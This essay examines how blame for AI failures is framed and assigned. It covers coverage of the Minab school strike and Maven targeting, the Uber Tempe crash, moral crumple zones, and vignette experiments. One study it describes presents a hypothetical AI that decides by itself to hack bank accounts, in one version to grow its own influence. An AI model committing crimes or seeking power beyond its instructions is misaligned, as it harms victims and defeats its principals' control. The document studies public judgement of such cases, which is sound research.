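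Close reporting on xAI's decisions appeared alongside bad headlines like "Grok apologizes". This makes it hard to believe The Present Age's stronger claim that such headlines create a world where Musk and his executives "face no scrutiny whatsoever". Its own essay cites Weatherbed's report and a Business Insider investigation in which twelve current and former xAI workers said they regularly encountered sexually explicit material involving child abuse while working on Grok. The investigation also reported that xAI had filed no reports of such material in 2024 with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for them. Techdirt also praised the Financial Times for an article that went through executives and others associated with xAI and X one by one. How the wording affects whom readers blame is a separate question, which experiments can address better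 than media critics can.

### The school in Minab

After the strike on the school, critics of military AI quickly suspected that a machine had chosen the target. The Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post had reported that the military was using Claude to identify targets in Iran, and Anthropic had just been in a public dispute with the Pentagon. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, software from the data-analysis company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had helped identify the school as a target, according to the Air Force Times.

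By then, reporters had a different explanation. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which collects and analyses intelligence for the Pentagon. The Washington Post (2026) likewise attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error.

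In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026), drawing on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite images to build target lists. He wrote that they had either missed new walls, a separate entrance and public information that a school was there, or failed to enter this information in the targeting database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. He also reported that a fixed site like this one would probably have come from a list compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets.

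The Philadelphia Inquirer column *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* had already called the argument about AI "something of a red herring". It suggested that the Pentagon and the White House would prefer the public to blame "a faceless computer program" rather than the people who programmed it or the commanders. They may well prefer that, but neither seems to have used the excuse. President Trump blamed Iran, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the military was still investigating. Those who raised the possibility of an AI error were mainly critics of the administration, and many were really asking about the human decision to rely on AI for targeting.

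"Humans, not AI" was also a rather vague answer. Albergotti's "thousands of people" is an extreme case of the problem of many hands, and a summary of his article, Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026), shortened it to "human error". According to more detailed reporting by the Los Angeles Times, summarised by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool. But that tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

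The human decisions that mattered most may therefore have concerned the upkeep of the target database rather than the satellite images. The database dated from the 1980s and still relied heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement was years late, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report that placed the failure closer to the strike. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, for reasons of "expediency", although the target-development software displayed such alerts.

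In September, a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review brought AI back into the coverage. As EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarised it, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

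Bloomberg's account thus included bad records, an AI system that passed them on as a recommendation, officers who believed it, and managers who had weakened an independent check. The headline of Erfan's partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), named only the AI as a cause, though the text underneath also listed outdated intelligence and a "gutted civilian-protection office". The headline also attributed the explanation to the Pentagon, when it came from anonymous sources describing an unpublished review.

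The OECD's incident monitor also lists the strike, in a record dated two weeks after it. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) states that Maven's "algorithmic recommendations contributed to a mistaken attack". This claim was poorly supported in March and seems better supported since Bloomberg's report, but the summary omits the records, the reviewers and the ignored warnings.

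| Headline on the same strike | Apparent cause | What the fuller accounts add |
|---|---|---|
| "U.S. Military Fired Missile at Elementary School in Iran" (The Intercept, March) | The American military | Why it chose the building |
| "Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School" (Gizmodo, March) | Data | Who kept the database, and who ignored warnings about old intelligence |
| "AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran" (OECD, March) | An AI system | The false record behind the recommendation, and the people who accepted it |
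| "Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike" (Newser, March) | Unidentified people | The analyst who noticed the change, and Maven's possible part |
| "Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School" (Erfan, September) | AI | Staff cuts, old intelligence and officers' trust in the software |

### What remains disputed about Minab

No official American finding has settled the matter. According to Airwars, by June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base. In July the Associated Press published its own account, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold back the findings until after the midterm elections. O'Connor noted that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote.

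A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that an American airstrike had hit the school and that there were reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, wrote that the mission thought the United States had targeted the school building intentionally, and had rejected the idea that a strike on the base next door hit it by accident. That finding does not rule out the explanation based on old records, because officers can deliberately target a building they wrongly believe is military.

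The accounts of AI's role are harder to reconcile. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify its most important targets. Albergotti's sources described a much older list, maintained by people. Both could be right if Maven drew its recommendations from that list. In that case the false record came from people, and nobody has shown that officers working more slowly, without Maven, would have caught it, since they might have relied on the same record.

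Claude's part is even less clear. The Decoder wrote that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, which would make it a plausible source of the error. Albergotti described it as scanning and summarising documents, and judged that language models could not yet make targeting decisions. Neither account shows what Claude did, if anything, with the records on this school. It is also unclear whether Central Command did target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

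David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the material behind each target. Even if Petraeus is right, the person who approved the strike may have had little chance to discover the mistake.

Amnesty International asked investigators to examine the intelligence gathering, the targeting decisions and the precautions, and how AI may have been used at each step. This approach is better because it doesn't require investigators to choose between a human and a machine as the cause.

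### What a larger sample can show

Critics collected the Grok headlines because they were misleading, so those headlines cannot show how often journalists leave people out. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied a far larger body of news in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They gathered links to about 1.2 million English-language articles that mentioned AI between January 2022 and October 2024, then kept those from national outlets with a suitable rating for political leaning. They were able to download 42,853 articles from 27 countries.

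The researchers used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to find articles that described an effect of AI, good or bad. One of them labelled 300 articles by hand to check the model's results. The model scored 0.82 on a measure that penalises both missed articles and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It then extracted 47,731 negative effects from 16,312 articles, about 38 percent of the sample. Societal risks were the most common, followed by risks to legal and other rights, and the mix varied with the outlet's political leaning.

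Harm is therefore a regular subject of AI news, which gives journalists many opportunities to assign responsibility. But Allaham and colleagues classified the kind of harm and did not record who or what each journalist blamed, so their figures cannot show how often journalists describe AI failures as automated. An article about a wrongful arrest would fall into the same category whether its author blamed an algorithm, the police or the company that sold the software.

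The researchers do argue that journalists, being structurally independent of companies, are well placed to expose decisions those companies would rather not discuss. Their examples include the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and COMPAS, an algorithm used in American courts to predict reoffending. They also trace the idea of "algorithmic accountability" to investigations in the news media. These celebrated successes show what reporting can do, but they are weak evidence of how a typical article covers an ordinary failure. The sample may even under-represent investigative work. The researchers could not download almost three-quarters of the articles on their final list because of paywalls, sign-up requirements and missing pages, and newspapers that pay for long investigations often charge people to read them.

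Anyone who coded articles by who or what they hold responsible would also have to follow each story for some time. A count of the Minab coverage up to 19 March would have included the Semafor report, whose sources cleared the AI, but not the Bloomberg report six months later, whose sources described Maven's recommendation.

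## Whom people blame when an AI causes harm

Critics of automated framing fear that people who hear "the AI did it" will blame the company less. People might instead blame the AI more and the company just as much, since they can be angry at both. The company's incentive to spend money on safety would weaken only if people blamed it less. Psychologists have fairly good evidence that some descriptions increase blame for the AI, but much less evidence that they reduce blame for the people behind it.

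Most of this evidence comes from experiments with vignettes, short invented stories in which researchers change a detail and see how readers' judgements change.

### The AI that hacked a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) paid British and American participants to read about Henry Brown, who tells a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system works out for itself that the most efficient way is to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, and it does so, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars. Participants scored Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen what happened. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without Brown's contribution and without the AI's.

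In the first experiment, 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and Brown's at 45. The gaps for causation (80 to 42) and foresight (68 to 38) were similar. In their written explanations, participants most often mentioned intention or foresight, followed by the AI's autonomy and the breaking of a norm.

Carro and Lagnado then varied how much the AI decided. When Brown explicitly ordered it to break into the accounts, the result reversed, and participants blamed Brown (87) more than the AI (47). In another version, Brown only told the AI about his political ambitions, and it chose its own goal after inferring that money would increase its own influence. Participants blamed this power-seeking AI no more than the one that had chosen a criminal way to carry out Brown's request (73 and 74). They evidently cared who had chosen the crime, but not whether the AI had also chosen the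 goal.

Participants also judged a human more harshly than a machine for the same choice. When the AI told Brown to generate money quickly and Brown decided to hack the bank, he scored 94, 20 points more than the AI had scored for making that decision. If people react this way to real events, the public may be less angry at a company when they think its software made a bad choice than when they think an employee did.

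These experiments cannot isolate the effect of automated framing, because Carro and Lagnado changed the facts of the story as well as its wording. In one vignette the AI obeys an order to rob a bank, and in another it has the idea itself. The second vignette also uses phrases such as "took the initiative" and "ultimately decided, autonomously", so participants may have been responding to the events, the language or both. And it opens with "Investigations confirmed", so participants faced none of the uncertainty that surrounds most real failures. After the Kiro outage, for example, Amazon and the Financial Times's sources disagreed about what had gone wrong.

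### Adding a negligent developer

In a further experiment with 159 participants, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had learned from its own security tests that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but released it anyway to beat competitors. The invented lab that sold its model after seeing it delete the wrong accounts made a similar choice. In the version where Brown set only the goal, the developer had not done adequate security tests, and experts said it could have anticipated the failure if it had.

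| What participants read | Blame for the AI | Blame for Brown | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hacking | 47 | 87 | Not asked |
| Brown sets only the goal | 74 | 50 | Not asked |
| The AI sets the goal and chooses the hacking | 73 | 49 | Not asked |
| Brown orders the hacking; the developer ignored a test result | 49 | 88 | 78 |
| Brown sets only the goal; the developer did too little testing | 68 | 36 | 82 |
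| Brown sets only the goal; the AI consists of a language model and a tool that acts | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | 28 | Not asked |

Blame for the developer stayed near 80 whether or not Brown had ordered the crime, while blame for Brown dropped from 88 to 36 when he had not. Participants judged a developer that ignored a warning about as harshly as one that had failed to look for it, though they thought the developer with the test result was better able to foresee the harm (81 against 62).

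Carro and Lagnado also compared these scores with those from the experiment without a developer. When Brown set only the goal, adding the developer lowered his blame from 50 to 36 and the AI's from 74 to 68. The fall in Brown's score was just large enough to be statistically significant and the AI's was not, so they concluded that a developer reduces the user's blame but not the AI's. The evidence for that contrast is weak, because they found no significant difference between the two falls. The version with the developer also said that Brown went grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised. This probably made him look worse, so the figures may understate how much the developer's presence reduced his blame.

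Brown's blame score fell even further, to 28, when the extra candidate for blame was software. Some participants read that the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the hacking, and a separate tool, which carried it out. This version of the story added no other person.

Carro and Lagnado regard their results as evidence against the responsibility gap, since participants were still inclined to blame humans when an autonomous AI caused the harm. But the gap concerns whether anyone can *fairly* be held responsible, which a survey of opinion cannot settle. The developer in their scenario had also skipped tests that might have caught the problem, so few philosophers would say the case involves a responsibility gap. A stricter study would describe a developer that had tested carefully and found no problem.

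Research on vehicles and weapons gives further reason to doubt that automation protects companies from blame. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024), in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, compared harms by human drivers and soldiers with identical harms by autonomous cars and robot soldiers. People assigned less blame to someone who merely used an autonomous car than to someone who drove an ordinary one. But as the humans became less involved, blame shifted to the manufacturers and the technology company's executives. This held whether participants rated each party separately or divided a fixed total of blame among them.

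In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues report an experiment with 2,647 people. Participants blamed an autonomous vehicle more than a human driver when they knew no details of the accident. They also assigned high blame to associated parties, such as the car company, but only when the vehicle was autonomous.

The explanation may be that when no person was controlling an AI, people look for whoever released it. A company that says an AI acted alone could therefore draw attention to itself, at least if it made the AI. That would help explain why Amazon, which sells Kiro, preferred to blame an engineer's permissions.

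### Changing only the words

Journalists and press officers usually choose how to describe a failure after it has happened, so the most relevant experiments keep the event the same and change the description. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, did this with 24 short accounts of accidents. In one, a worker at a car plant was repairing a conveyor belt when a sharp metal rod being moved by a nearby machine impaled the worker's shoulder. Some participants read that the machine was an "autonomous fabrication robot", and others that it was a "fabrication machine".

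Each of the 145 participants read eight accounts, four with a robot and four with a machine. They blamed the equipment slightly more when the text called it a robot, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. They also credited it with more agency, meaning abilities such as self-control, which seems to explain at least part of the extra blame. Blame for the human manager in charge of safety hardly changed. It was 0.03 points higher in the robot accounts, and any decrease within the margin of error was smaller than a tenth of a point.

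This is some of the best evidence that a label can increase blame for a machine without reducing blame for the people around it. However, the questions described the manager as "directly responsible" for employees' health and safety, so participants could more or less tell whom to hold accountable. A company that describes its own failure as automated is unlikely to include such a reminder.

Joo (2024), in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, tested a much stronger form of anthropomorphic description. Joo begins with a 2020 dispute at Stanford Medical Center, which included only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians in the first round of Covid-19 vaccinations. The hospital's leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms". Some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks" while holding signs that read "We don't trust them", so they apparently blamed both the software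 and the management.

In one of Joo's experiments, 163 participants read about an AI that had given high-status people priority for vaccines or censored important news. Some read a version in which the AI had a human identity. In the vaccine story, it was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. Participants blamed the humanlike AI more than the plain version (3.0 against 2.4 on a seven-point scale). Blame for the company did not fall and was slightly higher in the humanlike version (6.0 against 5.6), although that difference could easily be due to chance.

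Joo got a different result when participants had to divide 100 percent of the responsibility among five parties. The 101 participants read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. When the story described the AI as "Tony", a fun-loving guitar player who could make intentional decisions, the AI's average share rose from 6 to 10 percent and the company's fell from 29 to 23 percent.

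This is the clearest sign of scapegoating in Joo's research, but it is weak. The shares had to add up to 100, so any increase in Tony's share had to reduce someone else's. Joo also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With the usual two-tailed tests, neither change would have reached the conventional threshold for significance. Joo also advises caution because the result depended on how participants expressed their blame.

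The choice of scale matters even more when comparing Joo's results with those of Carro and Lagnado. An AI that scored 78 out of 100 sounds like the main culprit, while one with 6 or 10 percent of the responsibility sounds almost blameless. The studies also used different stories and gave participants different options. Carro and Lagnado's first participants could blame only the AI or the user whose innocent request it had turned into a crime, whereas Joo's could also choose a programmer, a management team, a company and a government. Joo collected the data in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and people may see AI differently now.

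*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used subtler and more realistic wording than giving an AI a dog or a guitar, which few news reports do. The final sample was 815 people in the United States with no background in computer science. Most read seven or eight pages of edited articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. One version of a passage on language models stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". The other referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them".

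Before and after reading, participants considered six short scenarios, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies. For each one, they ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI from most to least responsible. The developer or deployer's average rank started near the middle and changed by no more than 0.05 of a place in any group.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses, to judge whether such small changes indicated a real effect. For the developer's responsibility, the Bayes factor was 6.4 in favour of no effect, which they class as moderate evidence. This means the results were about six times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it had an effect of roughly the size the researchers considered meaningful. When they assumed that any effect would be half as large,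 the separate results for language models and recommendation systems became inconclusive. The experiment is therefore evidence against a sizeable immediate effect, but not against a small one.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how people respond to news of a particular failure. Hou and colleagues chose neutral explainer articles so that the writer's opinion of AI would not interfere with the effect of the language. The harms appeared only in the survey questions and involved different systems from those in the articles. The experiment therefore tested whether humanlike language in general reading affects later judgements about unrelated incidents. Someone who reads that Grok "apologised" for an image is in a different position, because the verb describes the event they are judging. Hou and colleagues also acknowledge that repeated exposure over months or years might have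 effects that a single session cannot detect.

To check that reading could change people's minds at all, Hou and colleagues gave 97 participants articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, these participants had a much more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but their ranking of the developer's responsibility did not change noticeably either. People's views on responsibility may be unusually stable, or the ranking's three places may be too few to register a modest change. The ranking also groups developers and deployers together, so it would miss any shift of blame from a lab to the shop that used its model.

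An older experiment, unrelated to AI, found that the grammar used to describe an event can affect how people judge it. In *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability* (2010), the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky had people read about a diner who accidentally started a restaurant fire. Those who read that she toppled a candle blamed her more, and thought she should pay more towards the damage, than those who read that the candle toppled. Wording also affected judgements of the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast, even among people who watched the video.

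Fausey and Boroditsky's results are the best support for critics who think that phrases such as xAI's "was implemented" affect what people believe a company owes. The parallel is incomplete because the diner appeared in both versions of the story, and there was no machine for readers to blame instead. Readers may also hold a company to a higher standard than a diner, however a sentence is worded.

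### Do missing people matter more than verbs?

Leaving the developer's decisions out of a story may affect blame more than the verbs a writer uses for the AI, since readers cannot blame a lab for skipping tests that the story doesn't mention. In experiments, labels and humanlike descriptions had small effects on blame for the machine and little or no reliable effect on blame for the people behind it. A developer whose negligence was part of the story was rated about 80 out of 100 for blame. No experiment varied both the wording and the developer's decisions, so the comparison between them is an inference from separate experiments.

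This inference has a gap because Carro and Lagnado did not ask about the developer when the story left it out, so there is no earlier score to compare with the 80. Joo's vaccine and censorship stories provide a rough substitute. They presented only the AI as acting and described no careless programmer or reckless executive. Yet when Joo asked about the programmers and the company, participants gave them 5.8 and 5.6 out of seven even in the plain version. When asked, people seem able to blame a developer that the story has barely mentioned.

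Hou and colleagues' articles give another reason for doubt. Their edits replaced humanlike verbs and also turned many systems from actors into tools. One version of the text on recommendation systems described the systems as "strongly influencing" what people buy, while the other said that companies use them to do so. Making companies the actors made no clear difference to the later rankings, though the edit did not tell readers about anything a company had done wrong.

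A questionnaire that lists the developer may remind participants of a party that the automated description left out, a reminder newspaper readers don't get. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a set of experiments on blame for authorities and their subordinates, notes that people who see harm look for someone to blame, and suggests that they might blame a single candidate if offered only one. Its experiments always asked about both parties, so they did not test this. If the suggestion is right, automated framing may affect whether people think of the company more than how harshly they judge it once they do.

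Researchers could run a better test using the deleted customer account. They could write four reports of it, varying whether the agent "deleted the account" or "decided to delete the account", and whether the report mentions the three complaints the shop had closed. They would first ask readers an open question, such as "Who is to blame?", and then show them a list. If readers who weren't told about the complaints still named the shop about as often as those who were, leaving out the shop's decisions would matter less than critics fear. If they named only the agent at first but blamed the shop heavily once they saw it on the list, the omission would have kept them from thinking of the shop.

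Even this experiment would miss much of what happens after a real failure. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* found that people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar mistakes. The paper cautions that participants read neutral descriptions on their own, and it expects media coverage and other people's opinions to widen the difference. Coverage could also narrow it, for example if reporters discover a skipped test or an ignored warning. Rating blame also requires no sacrifice, so a rating does not show whether the participant would complain to a regulator or stop buying from the brand.

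### Treating blame as a clue

Blame for a machine may contain useful information, whatever its source. Killoran and Park propose that institutions treat it as a diagnostic signal, as engineers treat an unusual sensor reading. They distinguish three kinds of complaint, each pointing to different human decisions. Customers of the invented shop might express these complaints as follows.

| Kind of blame | What a customer might say | What it may indicate | Decisions to examine |
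|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I have no idea why it did that." | People cannot see how the system works | What the lab and the shop disclosed |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't stop it." | The design took a decision away from people | Permissions, confirmation and review |
| Condemnation | "It should never be able to wipe six years of orders." | The system crossed a moral or safety boundary | Training, release and the rules for its use |

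Killoran and Park's proposal responds to Nissenbaum's long-standing objection that a computer makes a convenient scapegoat for the people behind it. They accept this danger and warn that institutions can use "autonomous decision-making" as a defence. But they object that the theory of scapegoating treats the public's reaction as a mere mistake. People blame modern AI partly because it really is opaque and unpredictable, and their anger shows that it has broken an expectation. Telling them that they have blamed the wrong target does not help an institution find the right one.

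This answer is sensible, but the categories still need testing. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* is an opinion article, and Killoran and Park leave it to later research to link kinds of blame to legal outcomes and accountability. A complaint may also suggest the wrong failure. When a customer cannot understand why her account vanished, her complaint sounds like a case of ignorance, but a confirmation step would probably have saved the account, while a clearer explanation of the agent would not.

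Describing the failure as automated could also make complaints less reliable as evidence. If the shop announces that its agent misread a request, later complaints may repeat that explanation, and counting them would partly measure the announcement's influence. Complaints made before the announcement would be more informative. The shop received three, which its customer-service manager closed as glitches.

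## How blame falls on the person nearest the machine

When Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to "user error", it blamed the employee closest to the agent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person closest to a complex automated system often gets the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone folds in a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation for working, because a human operator absorbs the blame. Elish thinks this can happen by accident or on purpose.

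On this account, blame falls on the person nearest the machine because engineers have spread control of aircraft, power stations and cars across software, sensors, designers and managers, but the public and the law still tend to look for one person in charge. American aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, even though the autopilot does most of the flying.

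### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system while trying to clear a clogged pipe. Automatic controls shut the reactor down and started backup pumps, as designed. But a relief valve opened and then jammed, so cooling water drained away. Staff had also left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, which blocked the backup supply.

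No indicator in the control room showed that the valves were closed, and the operators had to infer the level of cooling water from a separate tank, which stayed full. Alarms were going off around them, and they concluded that too much water was flowing. They switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press report, which Elish also quotes, blamed operators who "could not tell what was happening in the reactor" and mentioned the plant's confusing design only at the end. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. A presidential commission described systemic problems, but wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

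The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down. But the angle had become so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action set off an alarm. Neither junior pilot could tell from the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

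French investigators criticised the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training as well as the crew's responses, but American news outlets concentrated on the pilots. CNN explained only in the second half of its report that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Certification rules also encouraged blaming the pilots, because an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

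The pilots are a weaker example of misplaced blame than the operators at Three Mile Island. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, whereas the operators had misleading instruments. The case for sharing the blame is that the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft, and people lose skills they rarely use.

Elish also offers a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine. Its technicians saw an error message indicating that no dose had been delivered, so they could not know they were giving patients repeated overdoses. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, when months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident, and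 where the operator seemed able to prevent it.

Three accidents and a handful of headlines can show that operators sometimes take too much blame, but not how often. In experiments by McManus and colleagues, by contrast, greater automation shifted blame towards manufacturers and executives. The public may be less inclined to blame operators than newspapers, police and prosecutors are. The best-documented AI case involves all of these groups.

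### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The first headlines clearly used automated framing, such as the New York Times's "Self-Driving Uber Car Kills Pedestrian in Arizona, Where Robots Roam". Within days, websites and television channels were replaying footage of Vasquez glancing down at her lap and then gasping, and the coverage turned to her. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver. Elish points out that this was two months before federal investigators published even preliminary findings about the software.

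Those investigators worked for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that looks for the causes of transport accidents but does not assign legal fault. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
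|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane; plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
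| 1.2 | Predicts a collision; holds off braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Its developers had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them. Each time the software changed her classification, it also discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road.

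Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard, and Uber relied on the driver to make the impact less severe.

The Volvo's emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not choose between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But British researchers who restaged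 the crash on a closed course also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on, so the technical problem could be solved.

### One driver and very few checks

Uber had also removed a second person from the car. Until the autumn of 2017, one employee watched the road while another recorded problems on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to the driver, who recorded problems on a tablet. The company told the NTSB that this let it put more test cars on the road. It later told Wired that cost had not been a factor (*‘I’m the Operator’*, 2022).

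Former employees told Wired that managers urged staff to "crush miles", and by late 2017 Uber was boasting of 84,000 miles a week. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the drivers, said his colleagues were "very uneasy" about having drivers work alone. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to complain that drivers were damaging cars nearly every other day. He urged them to put the second person back in the cars.

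The cars had cameras pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban. It retrained nine and fired the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked a recording of Vasquez before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations filled that role without experience in safety management.

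The NTSB's investigators described the drivers' inattention as *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop watching a system closely when it usually works. Complacency gets worse as the system improves, because the person sees fewer failures. On the night of the crash, Vasquez was on her 73rd trip around the route in autonomous mode. In the 39 minutes before the crash, the car had signaled her to take over once.

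The industry had already seen people fail to monitor self-driving cars. Wired reports that in 2013 Google let employees commute in self-driving prototypes and told them to watch the road. They typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, and Google ended the experiment within weeks.

### What Vasquez did, and what happened to her

Vasquez still bears some of the blame. She spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the console while the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and earlier in the trip she had looked away for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Streaming service records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed.

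Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at the time. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports a different account that her lawyers gave later. They said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program that Uber employees used, on a work phone on her knee. She was not watching the road in either account, but if her lawyers were right, she was distracted by work rather than entertainment, which would make her conduct look less selfish and Uber's arrangements look worse.

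The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the software as the "probable cause". It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Visual Expert, a website critical of the investigation, argues that this conclusion contradicts the agency's own analysis of how badly people supervise automation. The two don't quite contradict each other, since a lapse can be both predictable and the immediate cause of a death. But calling the driver's lapse the probable cause and everything else a contributing factor makes the lapse sound more decisive than it was. If Uber had left the Volvo's automatic braking on, Herzberg might have lived even if the driver had looked down at the same moment.

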